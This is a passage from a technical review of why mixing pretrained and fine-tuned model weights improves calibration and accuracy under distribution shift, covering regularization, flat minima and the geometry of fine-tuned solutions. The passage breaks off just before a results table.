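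The two methods probably reach a similar ECE in different ways. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the fine-tuned CLIP's mean confidence on the shifts was 79%, the mixture's 74% and the temperature-scaled model's 70%. About half of the mixture's improvement in ECE would then come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. For Gemma-3-12B at α = 0.5, by the same calculation, higher accuracy accounts for only 4 points of the 27-point improvement, and lower confidence accounts for the rest.

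Other fine-tuning methods separate the two gains further. LP-FT trains the final layer before the rest of the network. CaRot, proposed by Oh and colleagues, trains the model to match images with texts, as in pretraining, and to imitate the predictions of a running average of its own weights.

| Fine-tuning method | Shifted ECE | After mixing | After temperature scaling | Accuracy gain from mixing (points) |
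|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.219 | 0.121 | 0.126 | 4.9 |
| LP-FT | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.098 | 1.7 |
| CaRot | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.093 | 1.3 |

Mixing made the CaRot model more accurate on shifted data without changing its ECE there, so the accuracy gain doesn't require better calibration. Temperature scaling made CaRot's calibration worse on the shifts, because a temperature that suits ImageNet may not suit other data.

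Hu and colleagues did not run this test on their language models. They argue that temperature scaling can't replace mixing because it can't raise accuracy and needs labelled examples for each task. They are right about accuracy, but whether each task needs its own labels depends on the model. For a given zero-shot CLIP, *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports nearly the same best temperature across datasets and prompts. Temperatures transfer less reliably for adapted models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024), a temperature fitted on ImageNet reduced the ECE of one adapted CLIP from 4.15% to 3.48% on new classes, but it didn't carry over to the classes used in the adaptation.

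*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) combined weight mixing with temperature scaling in language models. It mixed the weights of models trained repeatedly on their own correct solutions to mathematics problems with those of the original models. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. For Qwen-3-4B, self-training raised ECE from 0.093 to 0.273. Mixing alone lowered it to 0.240, temperature scaling alone to 0.154, and the two together to 0.168. Across six models, mixing before temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling alone in two, a higher ECE in two and the same ECE in two. However, self-training had barely changed calibration in some of these models, so there was little for mixing to correct.

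### Disagreement and overfitting

A single temperature divides all logits by the same number, but averaging lowers confidence most where the models disagree. In the two-class example, suppose the zero-shot logits differ by 1 in the opposite direction. Averaging the two models' logits then gives a difference of 1.5 and a confidence of 82%, while dividing the fine-tuned logits by 1.6 still gives 92%. If disagreement is a sign of error, averaging lowers confidence most on the predictions that are more likely to be wrong.

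Averaging logits reduces confidence less than averaging probabilities does. If one model gives a class 99% and the other gives it 60%, averaging the probabilities gives 80%, but averaging the logits gives 92%. *BUMP* (2026) also notes that averaging logits often produces sharper predictions. Weight averaging resembles logit averaging, so it should also reduce confidence less than averaging probabilities does.

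Experiments with similar runs suggest that disagreement isn't enough to explain the improvement. *Model soups* (2022) combined up to 20 fine-tuned CLIP models that differed only in their random seeds. Averaging their outputs improved both accuracy and calibration, while averaging their weights improved only accuracy. So two averages can have similar accuracy but different confidence. This makes it less likely that weight averaging alone calibrated the mixtures of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP. The obvious difference is that those mixtures included a model without the overconfidence that fine-tuning adds.

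The remaining explanation is overfitting, which is compatible with smaller logits. Without label smoothing, fine-tuning can keep increasing the logits, and moving back toward the pretrained weights reverses some of that increase. The 4.9-point difference in accuracy between the mixture and the temperature-scaled CLIP shows that mixing also changes which class ranks first. Rescaling the logits with a temperature therefore doesn't undo all the damage from overfitting.

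Calibration also improves without weight averaging when training keeps the model close to its starting point. In *Lipsum-FT*, standard fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.134 on four ImageNet shifts. Adding a penalty for departing from the zero-shot model's predictions reduced this to 0.073 and raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 59.6%.

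## Interpolation as regularization toward the pretrained weights

Fine-tuning can fit accidental patterns in the training examples or undo something useful that the model learned in pretraining. Regularization constrains training to limit such damage. Mixing looks like a form of regularization, because every mixture lies closer to θ<sub>0</sub> than the fine-tuned model does. Two older methods also keep a model near its starting weights. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)|θ − θ<sub>0</sub>|² to the training loss, and early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. If mixing helps only by keeping the weights near θ<sub>0</sub>, these methods should help about as much.

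### How much of the fine-tuning step each method keeps

Suppose the fine-tuning loss is a quadratic bowl with its lowest point at θ<sub>1</sub>. Along each axis of the bowl, moving a distance x from θ<sub>1</sub> raises the loss by hx²/2, where h is the curvature in that direction. Each method keeps some share of the step from θ<sub>0</sub> to θ<sub>1</sub>:

- An L2 penalty keeps h/(h + λ). The loss pulls toward θ<sub>1</sub> in proportion to h, the penalty pulls back in proportion to λ, and the weights settle where the two pulls balance.
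- Early stopping at time t keeps 1 − exp(−th), because gradient descent with very small steps closes the remaining gap at a rate proportional to h.
- Interpolation keeps α in every direction.

The table compares a steep direction (h = 10) with a flat one (h = 0.1), for λ = 1, t = 1 and α = 0.5. The last two columns give the L2 penalty that would keep the same share in that direction.

| Method | Share kept, steep | Share kept, flat | Equivalent λ, steep | Equivalent λ, flat |
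|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 0.909 | 0.091 | 1 | 1 |
| Early stopping | 0.99995 | 0.095 | 0.00045 | 0.95 |
| Interpolation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 |

The three methods coincide only if the curvature is the same in every direction. If that curvature is h, α = 0.5 gives the same weights as λ = h or t = 0.69/h. Otherwise, the penalty and early stopping keep most of the step in directions of high curvature and little of it in directions of low curvature, while interpolation keeps the same fraction in every direction.

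Early stopping and the L2 penalty have similar effects. If t = 1/λ, the shares they keep never differ by more than 0.20. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) cites an earlier proof that the error of the stopped model is then at most 1.69 times that of the penalized one. The paper itself proves that, for ordinary gradient descent with almost any schedule of learning rates, stopping early from a start at zero solves a regression problem with a separate L2 penalty for each direction, like the penalties in the table's second row. The stopped weights are also a mixture of the starting point and the minimum, with a different mixing coefficient in each direction.

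Interpolation corresponds to a penalty proportional to the curvature of the training loss. For a linear model with squared error, this penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the training data, regardless of how much the weights change. Training this model to match the labels with weight α and the zero-shot model's outputs with weight 1 − α gives exactly the interpolated weights (1 − α)θ<sub>0</sub> + αθ<sub>1</sub>.

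The contrast is weaker in practice because fine-tuning usually ends before it reaches a minimum. If it ends at time T, interpolation keeps a fraction α(1 − exp(−Th)) of the full step in a direction with curvature h. With T = 10 and α = 0.5, the fraction is 0.50 in the steep direction and 0.32 in the flat one.

### Averages that act as penalties

Averaging weights can also reproduce an L2 penalty exactly, if the average includes the right points along the training path. Suppose training stops at a random time, and early times are more likely, with density λ exp(−λt). The average share of the step it keeps is then

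∫ λ exp(−λt) [1 − exp(−th)] dt = 1 − λ/(λ + h) = h/(h + λ),

which is the share under an L2 penalty. Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, proved a version of this for linear regression. They average all the weights that training passes through, with shares that shrink by a constant factor at each step. In expectation, the average converges to the solution of ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. One training run therefore gives the solutions for many values of λ. WiSE-FT uses a cruder average of the same path, with a share of 1 − α for the first point and α for the last.

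The match holds only for expected weights. A stronger ridge penalty always lowers the variance, but a large λ in the average can raise it, because the average then depends mostly on a few early steps and their noise doesn't average out. In a simplified form of Neu and Rosasco's bound, the variance after n steps with learning rate η has the factor 1/n + ηλ/2 in place of 1/n. At the usual choice, λ = 1/(ηn), this factor is 1.5 times as large.

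Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging*, extended the result to learning rates that change during training, Nesterov's accelerated method, and preconditioned training, which rescales the gradient by a fixed matrix. If that matrix is the curvature, the average shrinks the step equally in every direction, as interpolation does. For other losses with positive curvature everywhere, they guarantee only that the average lies between the solutions for two penalties, and the gap between those penalties grows with the range of curvatures. For example, if the curvature ranges from 1 to 3, an average designed for λ = 5 lies between the solutions for λ = 3 and λ = 7.

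Wu and colleagues averaged checkpoints of image networks, which raised accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2% in one case and by 0.2 and 0.6 points in two others. They trained these networks from random weights and left the first 60 of 300 epochs out of the average, so the gains can't come from staying close to a useful starting point.

A penalty toward old weights is itself a series of small interpolations. In *How Do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021), each weight has an importance a for earlier tasks, and its penalized update becomes

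θ ← (1 − ηλa)θ + ηλa θ<sub>0</sub> − η × gradient.

At ηλa = 0.01, every step first moves the weight 1% of the way back to its old value. Only 37% of a gradient step's effect remains after 100 more steps, so the penalty works like a lower learning rate for important weights. If ηλa exceeds 1, the pull overshoots the old value, and training can become unstable. In one network with 1.2 million weights, five weights above this threshold were enough to make training unstable.

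WiSE-FT interpolates once, after training, whereas regularization during training repeatedly pulls the weights toward θ<sub>0</sub>. Each pull changes the weights at which the network computes its next gradient, so in a real network the two procedures can produce quite different weights even if they move equally far from θ<sub>0</sub>.

### Why a partial step can beat both endpoints

Let b be the distance from θ<sub>0</sub> to the best possible weight in some direction, and suppose that fine-tuning reaches the best weight on average, with variance v across training runs. If a method keeps a share s of the step, the expected squared distance from the best weight is

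(1 − s)² b² + s² v.

A larger share lowers the squared bias (the first term) but raises the variance. The best share is b²/(b² + v), which gives a lower expected error than either endpoint, as in the earlier formula for two models with independent errors. Sonthalia and colleagues give the same reason for stopping early in the least-squares setting, where the error from unlearned signal shrinks and the error from fitted noise grows as training continues.

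The best method depends on where the pretrained weights are wrong. The table below uses the same steep and flat directions as before and counts errors in proportion to h, as the loss does. It sets v = 1/h because training data determine flat directions poorly. Each entry is the total expected error with that method at its best setting.

| Model | b² = 1 in both directions | b² = 0.1 steep, 10 flat |
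|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10.1 | 2.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| L2 penalty | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Early stopping | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| Interpolation | 1.67 | 1.00 |

Every method beats both endpoints in both columns. When the pretrained weights are equally far off in each direction, the L2 penalty is exactly right and interpolation is clearly worse. Interpolation does better than the L2 penalty when the pretrained weights are further off in flat directions than in steep ones, as they would be if pretraining had already corrected the errors that raise the loss most.

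Under distribution shift, interpolation can help even when it doesn't reduce variance. Fine-tuning moves the weights toward the best values for the reference data, which may not be the best for shifted data. If it moves a weight from 0 to 3 and the best value for shifted data is 2, then α = 2/3 removes the error. If the best value is −1, every mixture is worse than the pretrained weight. Knowing that interpolation is a form of regularization isn't enough to determine which case applies.

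### Penalties and early stopping in CLIP

Wortsman and colleagues compared these methods on the mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16). They plotted accuracy on the five shifts against accuracy on ImageNet, and varying α traced a curve from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one. No learning rate, training length, stopping point or L2 penalty toward θ<sub>0</sub> that they tried matched the best mixtures. Increasing the learning rate from 10<sup>−7</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy on the shifts by 8. Stronger random changes to the training images had a similar effect.

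Some combination of settings might still come closer, but the comparison is evidence against the simplest regularization account, in which any method that stays near θ<sub>0</sub> works equally well. In the quadratic model, interpolation can win, but only under assumptions about the pretrained weights that nobody has checked for CLIP.

One alternative did follow the curve. An exponential moving average keeps a running average μ of the weights and updates it at every step by μ ← βμ + (1 − β)θ. If μ starts at θ<sub>0</sub>, then after T steps θ<sub>0</sub> still has a share of β<sup>T</sup>. The result is exactly an interpolation with

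α = 1 − β<sup>T</sup>

between θ<sub>0</sub> and an average of the later weights. In a run of 20,000 steps, β = 0.9999 gives α = 0.86 and β = 0.99999 gives α = 0.18. This moving average therefore isn't independent support for regularization. It is WiSE-FT with a slightly different endpoint, and its success suggests that replacing the final weights with an average of the training path changes little.

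Fine-tuning only the final layer removes the network's nonlinearity from the comparison. Wortsman and colleagues compared interpolation here with a weight penalty and with distillation, which trains the classifier to match the zero-shot model's outputs as well as the labels. Interpolation did as well as or better than both, and the weight penalty was in most cases slightly worse than distillation. This ranking fits the linear case above, where matching a blend of labels and zero-shot outputs is equivalent to interpolating. The equivalence holds only approximately here because the classifier was trained with cross-entropy.

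### Early and late checkpoints of reasoning models

Pass@K is the probability that a language model solves a mathematics problem in at least one of K independent attempts. If a single attempt at problem x succeeds with probability ρ<sub>x</sub>, Pass@K for that problem is 1 − (1 − ρ<sub>x</sub>)<sup>K</sup>. Fine-tuning a model on worked solutions usually keeps raising Pass@1, but Pass@K for larger K often peaks early and then falls as its attempts converge on one line of reasoning.

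*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) countered this by mixing two checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run. In the main experiments, on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the earlier checkpoint came after one epoch and the later one after up to ten. Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the earlier checkpoint, not the pretrained model. For a range of α, the mixture had a higher Pass@1 than the later checkpoint and a higher Pass@K than the earlier one, on both GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH500 (competition problems). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on general reasoning data, also improved on both measures on AIME24, a harder competition set.

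To explain this, Dang and colleagues prove a bound on the average of Pass@K over test problems. For K of 2 or more,

average Pass@K ≤ 1 − [ (average of 1 − ρ<sub>x</sub>)² + Var(ρ<sub>x</sub>) ]<sup>K/2</sup>.

They call the average failure rate the bias and Var(ρ<sub>x</sub>) the variance. A model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem and a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest both have a Pass@1 of 50%. The first has zero variance and a Pass@4 of 94%. The second has a variance of 0.25 and a Pass@4 of 50%, because repeated attempts don't help. The bound gives 94% for the first and 75% for the second, so it ranks them correctly but can be loose.

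This variance measures how much one model's success rate differs between problems, whereas the variance in the earlier decomposition measured how much predictions on one input differ between training runs. If every training run produced the same model, the variance across runs would be zero, but that model could still always solve some problems and never solve others. These results therefore don't show that mixing lowers the variance across runs. "Bias" also has a different meaning here, since it is the average failure rate.

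On GSM8K, Dang and colleagues compared the distribution of failure rates under three remedies:

| Change from the last checkpoint | Average failure rate | Variance across problems |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Higher | Lower |
| Sampling at temperature 1.5 | Higher | Lower |
| Equal mixture with the early checkpoint | Lower | Lower |

A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely, which diversifies the attempts but makes each one less reliable. At temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, no single checkpoint reached the final mixture's Pass@K. As with CLIP's calibration, rescaling a finished model's outputs doesn't reproduce the gain in accuracy.

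The comparison with early stopping is harder to explain with the quadratic model. In that model, an equal mixture of the checkpoints from t = 1 and t = 10 keeps all of the step where the curvature h is 10 and 0.36 of it where h = 0.1, and so does stopping at t = 4.5. The shares differ at intermediate curvatures (at h = 1, the mixture keeps 0.82 and early stopping keeps 0.99), but the mixture should behave much like an intermediate checkpoint. In the experiments, the mixture was better than the checkpoints on both measures, so something besides a shorter step must be involved, such as the cancellation of errors or the network's nonlinearity.

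The mixture also did 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint on MATH500 when another model or a majority vote chose the answer from several attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers reached a higher Pass@1 with less data when it started from the mixture than when it started from an early or late checkpoint. In a simplified setting with several equally good strategies, Dang and colleagues prove that standard reinforcement learning can't restore diversity that the starting model lacks.

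### Better weights away from the path

Regularization also excludes some models that may be better. When several models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights θ<sub>0</sub>, merging methods usually add a weighted sum of their weight changes to θ<sub>0</sub> and tune only the coefficients. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* calls this implicit regularization because it confines the search to the span of those changes. With one fine-tuned model, the search is limited to the line through θ<sub>0</sub> and θ<sub>1</sub>.

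To measure how much the restriction lowers accuracy, its experiments trained all the merged model's weights on the data normally reserved for tuning coefficients. On nine image tasks with a small CLIP, this raised average accuracy by 9 to 20 points, depending on the merging method. The part of the update inside the span changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the gain required moving outside the span. Random sampling, without gradient descent, can also find better weights there. For one method, sampling with a single extra direction raised accuracy from 65.1%, the best result inside the span, to 68.8%.

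With very little data, the restriction can help. In a merge of two tasks, training all the weights did worse than tuning coefficients when examples were scarcest, but better once there were more. This is because tuning a few coefficients has higher bias but much lower variance, as the earlier measurements showed.

Those experiments had labelled examples from the same tasks as the test images. WiSE-FT's shifted data are unlabelled, and further training on reference data could raise reference accuracy while lowering accuracy on shifts. So the best weights probably aren't on the interpolation path, but knowing this doesn't give us a way to find better ones for an unknown shift.

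*Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) introduces MonoSoup, a method that uses no data and can produce weights off the line between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. It takes the change that fine-tuning made to each layer and uses singular value decomposition to split it into a few strong directions and many weak ones. It then scales the two parts by different shares that add up to one. If both shares were 0.5, the result would be WiSE-FT's equal mixture. The weak part gets a larger share when it accounts for more of the change, or when its strongest direction is nearly as strong as the strongest overall.

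They edited 70 versions of a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32), each fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. The table shows four of them. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 75.4% on ImageNet and 46.2% on the five distribution shifts.

| Fine-tuned model (accuracy, %) | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after | Shifts, before | Shifts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the shifts | 78.1 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 50.9 |
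| Best on ImageNet | 80.4 | 80.3 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 75.0 | 77.4 | 38.6 | 45.2 |
| Worst on the shifts | 76.5 | 78.0 | 36.7 | 42.8 |

The large gains come from the two worst models, and under distribution shift these gains only recover accuracy that fine-tuning had lost. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the edit added 0.7 to 1.9 points on two harder variants of GSM8K. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report gains of about 9 points there, but they compare the edited model with the base model, so their figure includes the effect of fine-tuning.

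Since both shares are below one, part of MonoSoup's gain could come from ordinary shrinkage toward the starting weights. But interpolating from the starting weights to the edited model gave a better trade-off between ImageNet and shifted accuracy than interpolating to the original fine-tuned model, on all five shifts and averaged over the 70 models. Varying α already adjusts the overall shrinkage, so the remaining advantage probably comes from shrinking some directions more than others. Removing the weak directions altogether lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifts, even when the strong ones contained 95% of the squared size of the change.

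## Flat loss regions and the centre of the fine-tuned solutions

Two geometric explanations are based on where the averaged weights end up, rather than on how regularization limits the distance fine-tuning moves them. The first is that the averaged weights lie in a flat region of the loss landscape, where moving the weights changes the loss little. The second is that they lie near the centre of a region that the fine-tuned solutions surround.

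### What the flatness bound controls

A distribution shift changes the loss surface and moves its minimum. Suppose the surface is a bowl with curvature h and the shift slides it sideways by 0.5. The loss at the old minimum rises by h × 0.5²/2, which is 1.25 in a sharp bowl (h = 10) and 0.0125 in a flat one (h = 0.1).

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, built a method on this idea. SWAD averages the weights from every step of a single training run, starting when the loss on held-out data stops improving and ending when it has clearly risen. To justify looking for flat regions, they prove a bound for losses between 0 and 1:

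loss on shifted data < L<sub>γ</sub>(θ) + ½ × divergence + sampling error.

L<sub>γ</sub>(θ) is the highest training loss at any weights within a distance γ of θ, so it is small only where the loss is low and flat. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and shifted distributions assign to the same set of inputs.

Only the first term depends on which weights training finds, and the other two can be so large that the bound doesn't limit the loss. If the training inputs are all photographs and the shifted inputs all sketches, half the divergence is 1, the highest possible loss. The sampling error grows with the number of weights. Cha and colleagues trained a network with 23 million weights on datasets as small as 10,000 images. At that size, the sampling error exceeds 70 if the weight space is ten times as wide as γ. The bound gives a reason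 to prefer flat regions but can't predict how much accuracy they add.

Their measurements are more informative. On PACS, they moved each model's weights a fixed distance in 100 random directions and recorded the average rise in loss. SWAD had the smallest rise in every comparison, on both the training domains and the shifted one. Better accuracy on the training domains doesn't explain SWAD's advantage under shift. CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from two others, nearly matched SWAD on the training domains (97.6% against 97.7%) but scored lower on the shifted ones (83.8% against 87.1%).

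### Three objections

Ramé and colleagues argue that flatness can't fully explain these gains, because the bound adds separate terms for flatness and divergence. A flatter solution lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is severe or absent, and it leaves the divergence unchanged. The bound therefore doesn't explain why averaging should help with shifted data in particular.

*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial answer. It divides the possible examples into cells and bounds how much the loss can vary within a cell, which is less for flatter solutions. A shift that only moves examples within their cells adds nothing to the divergence term, so flat solutions tolerate small shifts better. But the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed,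 and a shift that moves examples into other cells still counts in full toward the divergence term.

The other two objections concern sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that optimizes flatness directly. At each step, it looks for the nearby weights with the highest loss and then reduces the loss there. Cha and colleagues tested it with and without SWAD on the DomainBed datasets:

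| Accuracy on shifted data (%) | Standard | SAM | Standard + SWAD | SAM + SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 85.8 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 45.3 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.3 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Mean | 63.3 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 65.5 |

The standard column comes from earlier work with shorter training on DomainNet. Cha and colleagues got a mean of 64.2% when they repeated standard training. Against that baseline, SWAD gains about 2.7 points rather than 3.6, and SAM gains only 0.3.

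If flatness explained the advantage of averaging, a method that optimizes for flatness, such as SAM, should do at least as well. Ramé and colleagues compared the two on OfficeHome's artistic images, where a standard model scored 62.9%, SAM 63.5% and an average of weights from one training run 65.0%. SAM was about as flat as the average, measured by the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. Cha and colleagues, however, found that SWAD, an averaging method, was flatter than SAM, which would fit the higher accuracy of averaging. The two groups measured flatness differently, but their measures are proportional for small changes to the weights, so the disagreement more likely comes from the different datasets and averaging schemes. SAM's lower accuracy is therefore not decisive evidence against the flatness account.

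The flatness account is harder to reconcile with the results of combining SAM with averaging. Ramé and colleagues found that the combination gives flatter solutions than either method alone but is no more accurate than plain averaging on the artistic images. When they averaged 20 separate runs, adding SAM lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 66.7%. They cite earlier work in which the same combination helped on reference data. In the table, adding SAM to SWAD lowers its mean by 1.4 points. However, two-thirds of that drop comes from TerraIncognita, and Cha and colleagues didn't tune SAM's settings for the combination.

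Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM limits how much the weights vary during training, so the averaged checkpoints are less diverse. Ramé and colleagues tested this and found that two checkpoints from a SAM run make more similar errors than two from a standard run. Both groups therefore attribute the result to reduced diversity, which is part of the covariance account.

### Sharpness in fine-tuned CLIP

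Flatness is also hard to define. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged but alters the curvature of the loss. Adaptive sharpness avoids this by moving each weight in proportion to its size before measuring the rise in loss.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured flatness for a small CLIP model and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Flatness did not predict accuracy on ImageNet, and the flatter models made more errors on ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A. The learning rate probably explains this, since higher rates gave flatter models but also changed CLIP's original features more. Flatness is therefore not a general guide to accuracy on shifted data, though the result doesn't show that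 flatness itself does harm.

*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) examined sharpness along the interpolation path rather than in separate fine-tuned models, using nine fine-tuned CLIP models and ImageNet-A. Overall sharpness again did not predict which mixtures would be accurate, but the sharpness of single layers was more informative. When no mixture beat the zero-shot model, at least one layer had near-zero sharpness. When some mixture did beat it, a layer reached near-zero sharpness at the accuracy peak, and accuracy fell past that point.

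The flatness account suggests the reverse, since a flat layer should be harmless. One possible reason is that a plateau of high loss is also flat. Average sharpness can also be near zero because the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Before mixing, Abdollahpoorrostam set a random half of the fine-tuned model's weights in such layers to zero, and in two models this prevented the collapse in accuracy. Near-zero sharpness may therefore indicate a damaged layer.

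More recent work also weakens the case for a general link between flatness and accuracy, though it doesn't test weight averages. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalize poorly even when the loss is convex. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later starts to get new ones right. Flatness wasn't necessary for this change and didn't reliably cause it, but SAM made it happen much sooner.

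### The centre of a basin

Two solutions can be equally flat but differ in how close they are to the edge of the flat region. In a one-dimensional example, the loss is zero for any weight between −1 and 1 and rises steeply outside that range. Two training runs end at −0.9 and 0.9, and their average is 0. All three points have zero loss and zero curvature. If a distribution shift moves the flat region to between −0.5 and 1.5, the solution at −0.9 falls outside it and its loss rises, while the average still has zero loss.

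Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned pairs of networks from the same pretrained weights and found no barrier between the two solutions. On clip art, the solutions were 178 apart in weight space, compared with 822 for two networks trained from random weights. They conjectured, in a single sentence, that interpolating between two solutions in one basin generally gives a point closer to the basin's centre, which might generalize better than the endpoints.

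Cha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted the loss on the plane through three checkpoints of one training run. The checkpoints lay at the edge of a flat region and their average lay near the middle, for both the training loss and the loss on shifted data.

The conjecture doesn't directly cover a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version. Zero-shot CLIP is far less accurate on ImageNet than any fine-tuned version, so its weights aren't at the bottom of the loss basin, and there is no obvious reason for the path from the fine-tuned weights to the zero-shot weights to pass near the centre.

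### Fine-tuned models on a thin shell

Jang, Yun and Han (2024) give a reason in *Model Stock*. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. For each layer, the change in weights from θ<sub>0</sub> had almost exactly the same length l in every run, and the angle φ between any two runs' changes was also almost constant.

These two facts determine the rest of the geometry. Let v<sub>i</sub> be the change in run i and μ the mean change over very many runs, so that θ<sub>0</sub> + μ is the centre. The inner product of two different changes is l² cos φ. Averaging over many runs gives v<sub>i</sub> · μ = l² cos φ and also μ · μ = l² cos φ. Therefore:

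- (v<sub>i</sub> − μ) · μ = 0, so the lines from the centre to θ<sub>0</sub> and to any fine-tuned model meet at a right angle.
- |v<sub>i</sub> − μ|² = l²(1 − cos φ), so every fine-tuned model is equally far from the centre.

The fine-tuned models thus lie on a thin shell, with none near its centre. Random noise produces this pattern in high dimensions. If each run makes the same systematic change and adds its own independent noise across millions of weights, the noise has nearly the same length in every run and is nearly perpendicular between any two runs.

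Jang and colleagues took the average of all 50 models as the centre and compared it with smaller averages:

| Models averaged | Distance from the centre | ImageNet (%) | Five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.19 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.44 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

Accuracy rises steadily toward the centre. The distances also match what independent noise would give, under which an average of N of the 50 models should lie at a distance from the centre proportional to √(1/N − 1/50). The 1/50 appears because the centre is itself an average of those models. Starting from a distance of 13.13, this predicts 9.19, 7.43 and 5.63.

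### A step toward the zero-shot weights

Because of the right angle at the centre, interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned models can bring the weights closer to the centre, as averaging extra fine-tuning runs would. In coordinates with θ<sub>0</sub> at (0, 0), the centre at (1, 0) and the fine-tuned model at (1, 1), the second coordinate represents the noise of this particular run. The mixture with coefficient α is at (α, α), and its distance from the centre is 1 at α = 1, 0.79 at α = 0.75 and 0.71 at α = 0.5. As α decreases further, the distance grows again, reaching 1 at θ<sub>0</sub>.

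In general, if θ<sub>0</sub> is at distance m from the centre and the fine-tuned model at distance s, then

distance² = (1 − α)² m² + α² s².

Moving a little way from the fine-tuned model toward θ<sub>0</sub> always reduces the distance to the centre, and the closest point is at α = m²/(m² + s²), which equals cos φ. Model Stock uses the same geometry with two fine-tuned models. It averages them, then interpolates between θ<sub>0</sub> and that average, giving the average a share of 2 cos φ/(1 + cos φ) in each layer. In the example, φ is 60° and the share is 2/3, which reduces the distance from 0.71 for the plain average to 0.58. Choosing the share requires no labelled data.

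This is the formula for shrinkage toward the pretrained weights, with the centre in place of the best possible weights. The shell geometry is therefore variance reduction described in weight space, not a separate mechanism. It is also compatible with the flatness account, because the same noise raises the loss less in a flatter region.

Another experiment supports this reading on reference data. Interpolating between two models fine-tuned with different settings raised ImageNet accuracy. The gain disappeared when Jang and colleagues first averaged 20 seeds for each setting, which removed the noise, and then interpolated between those averages. Noise reduction may also be why mixing zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP improves accuracy on ImageNet itself, which the account based on spurious features could not explain.

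### Closeness to the centre and accuracy on shifted data

Removing the noise helps more on shifted data. Going from one model to the average of 50 adds 2.5 points on the five shifts and 0.9 on ImageNet. The variance account predicts this larger gain for inputs far from the training data. The geometry alone does not explain it, because the distances in weight space are the same for every test set.

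Closeness to the centre doesn't explain the whole gain. When Jang and colleagues applied Model Stock to two of the finished models, the merged model was 7.62 from the centre and scored 50.4% on the shifts. The plain average of three models was slightly closer, at 7.44, but scored only 48.2%. The centre itself scored 48.85%, so at least 1.5 points of Model Stock's accuracy must come from something other than removing noise. Using more fine-tuned models brought Model Stock closer to the centre (6.49, then 5.16), but its accuracy on the shifts fell to 50.2% and then 49.8%. On ImageNet, by contrast, points at similar distances from the centre had similar accuracy.

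The Model Stock points are distinctive because they are displaced from the centre toward θ<sub>0</sub>. Jang and colleagues also mapped the error on the plane through θ<sub>0</sub>, one fine-tuned model and the centre. For all five shifted sets, the lowest error lay on the line between θ<sub>0</sub> and the centre. Moving away from that line adds noise, which the shell geometry describes well. A model's position along the line sets how much of the systematic effect of fine-tuning it keeps, but the geometry doesn't determine how much is best for shifted data.

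## Why accuracy on shifted data peaks closer to the zero-shot model

The best mixing coefficient α depends on the test data. For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet peaks when the fine-tuned model has about two-thirds of the weight, while average accuracy on the five shifted test sets peaks when that model has a little over one-third. Wortsman and colleagues measured both curves at 21 values of α.

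### The full sweep

The table shows every second value for the mid-sized CLIP (ViT-B/16) and the large one (ViT-L/14@336px).

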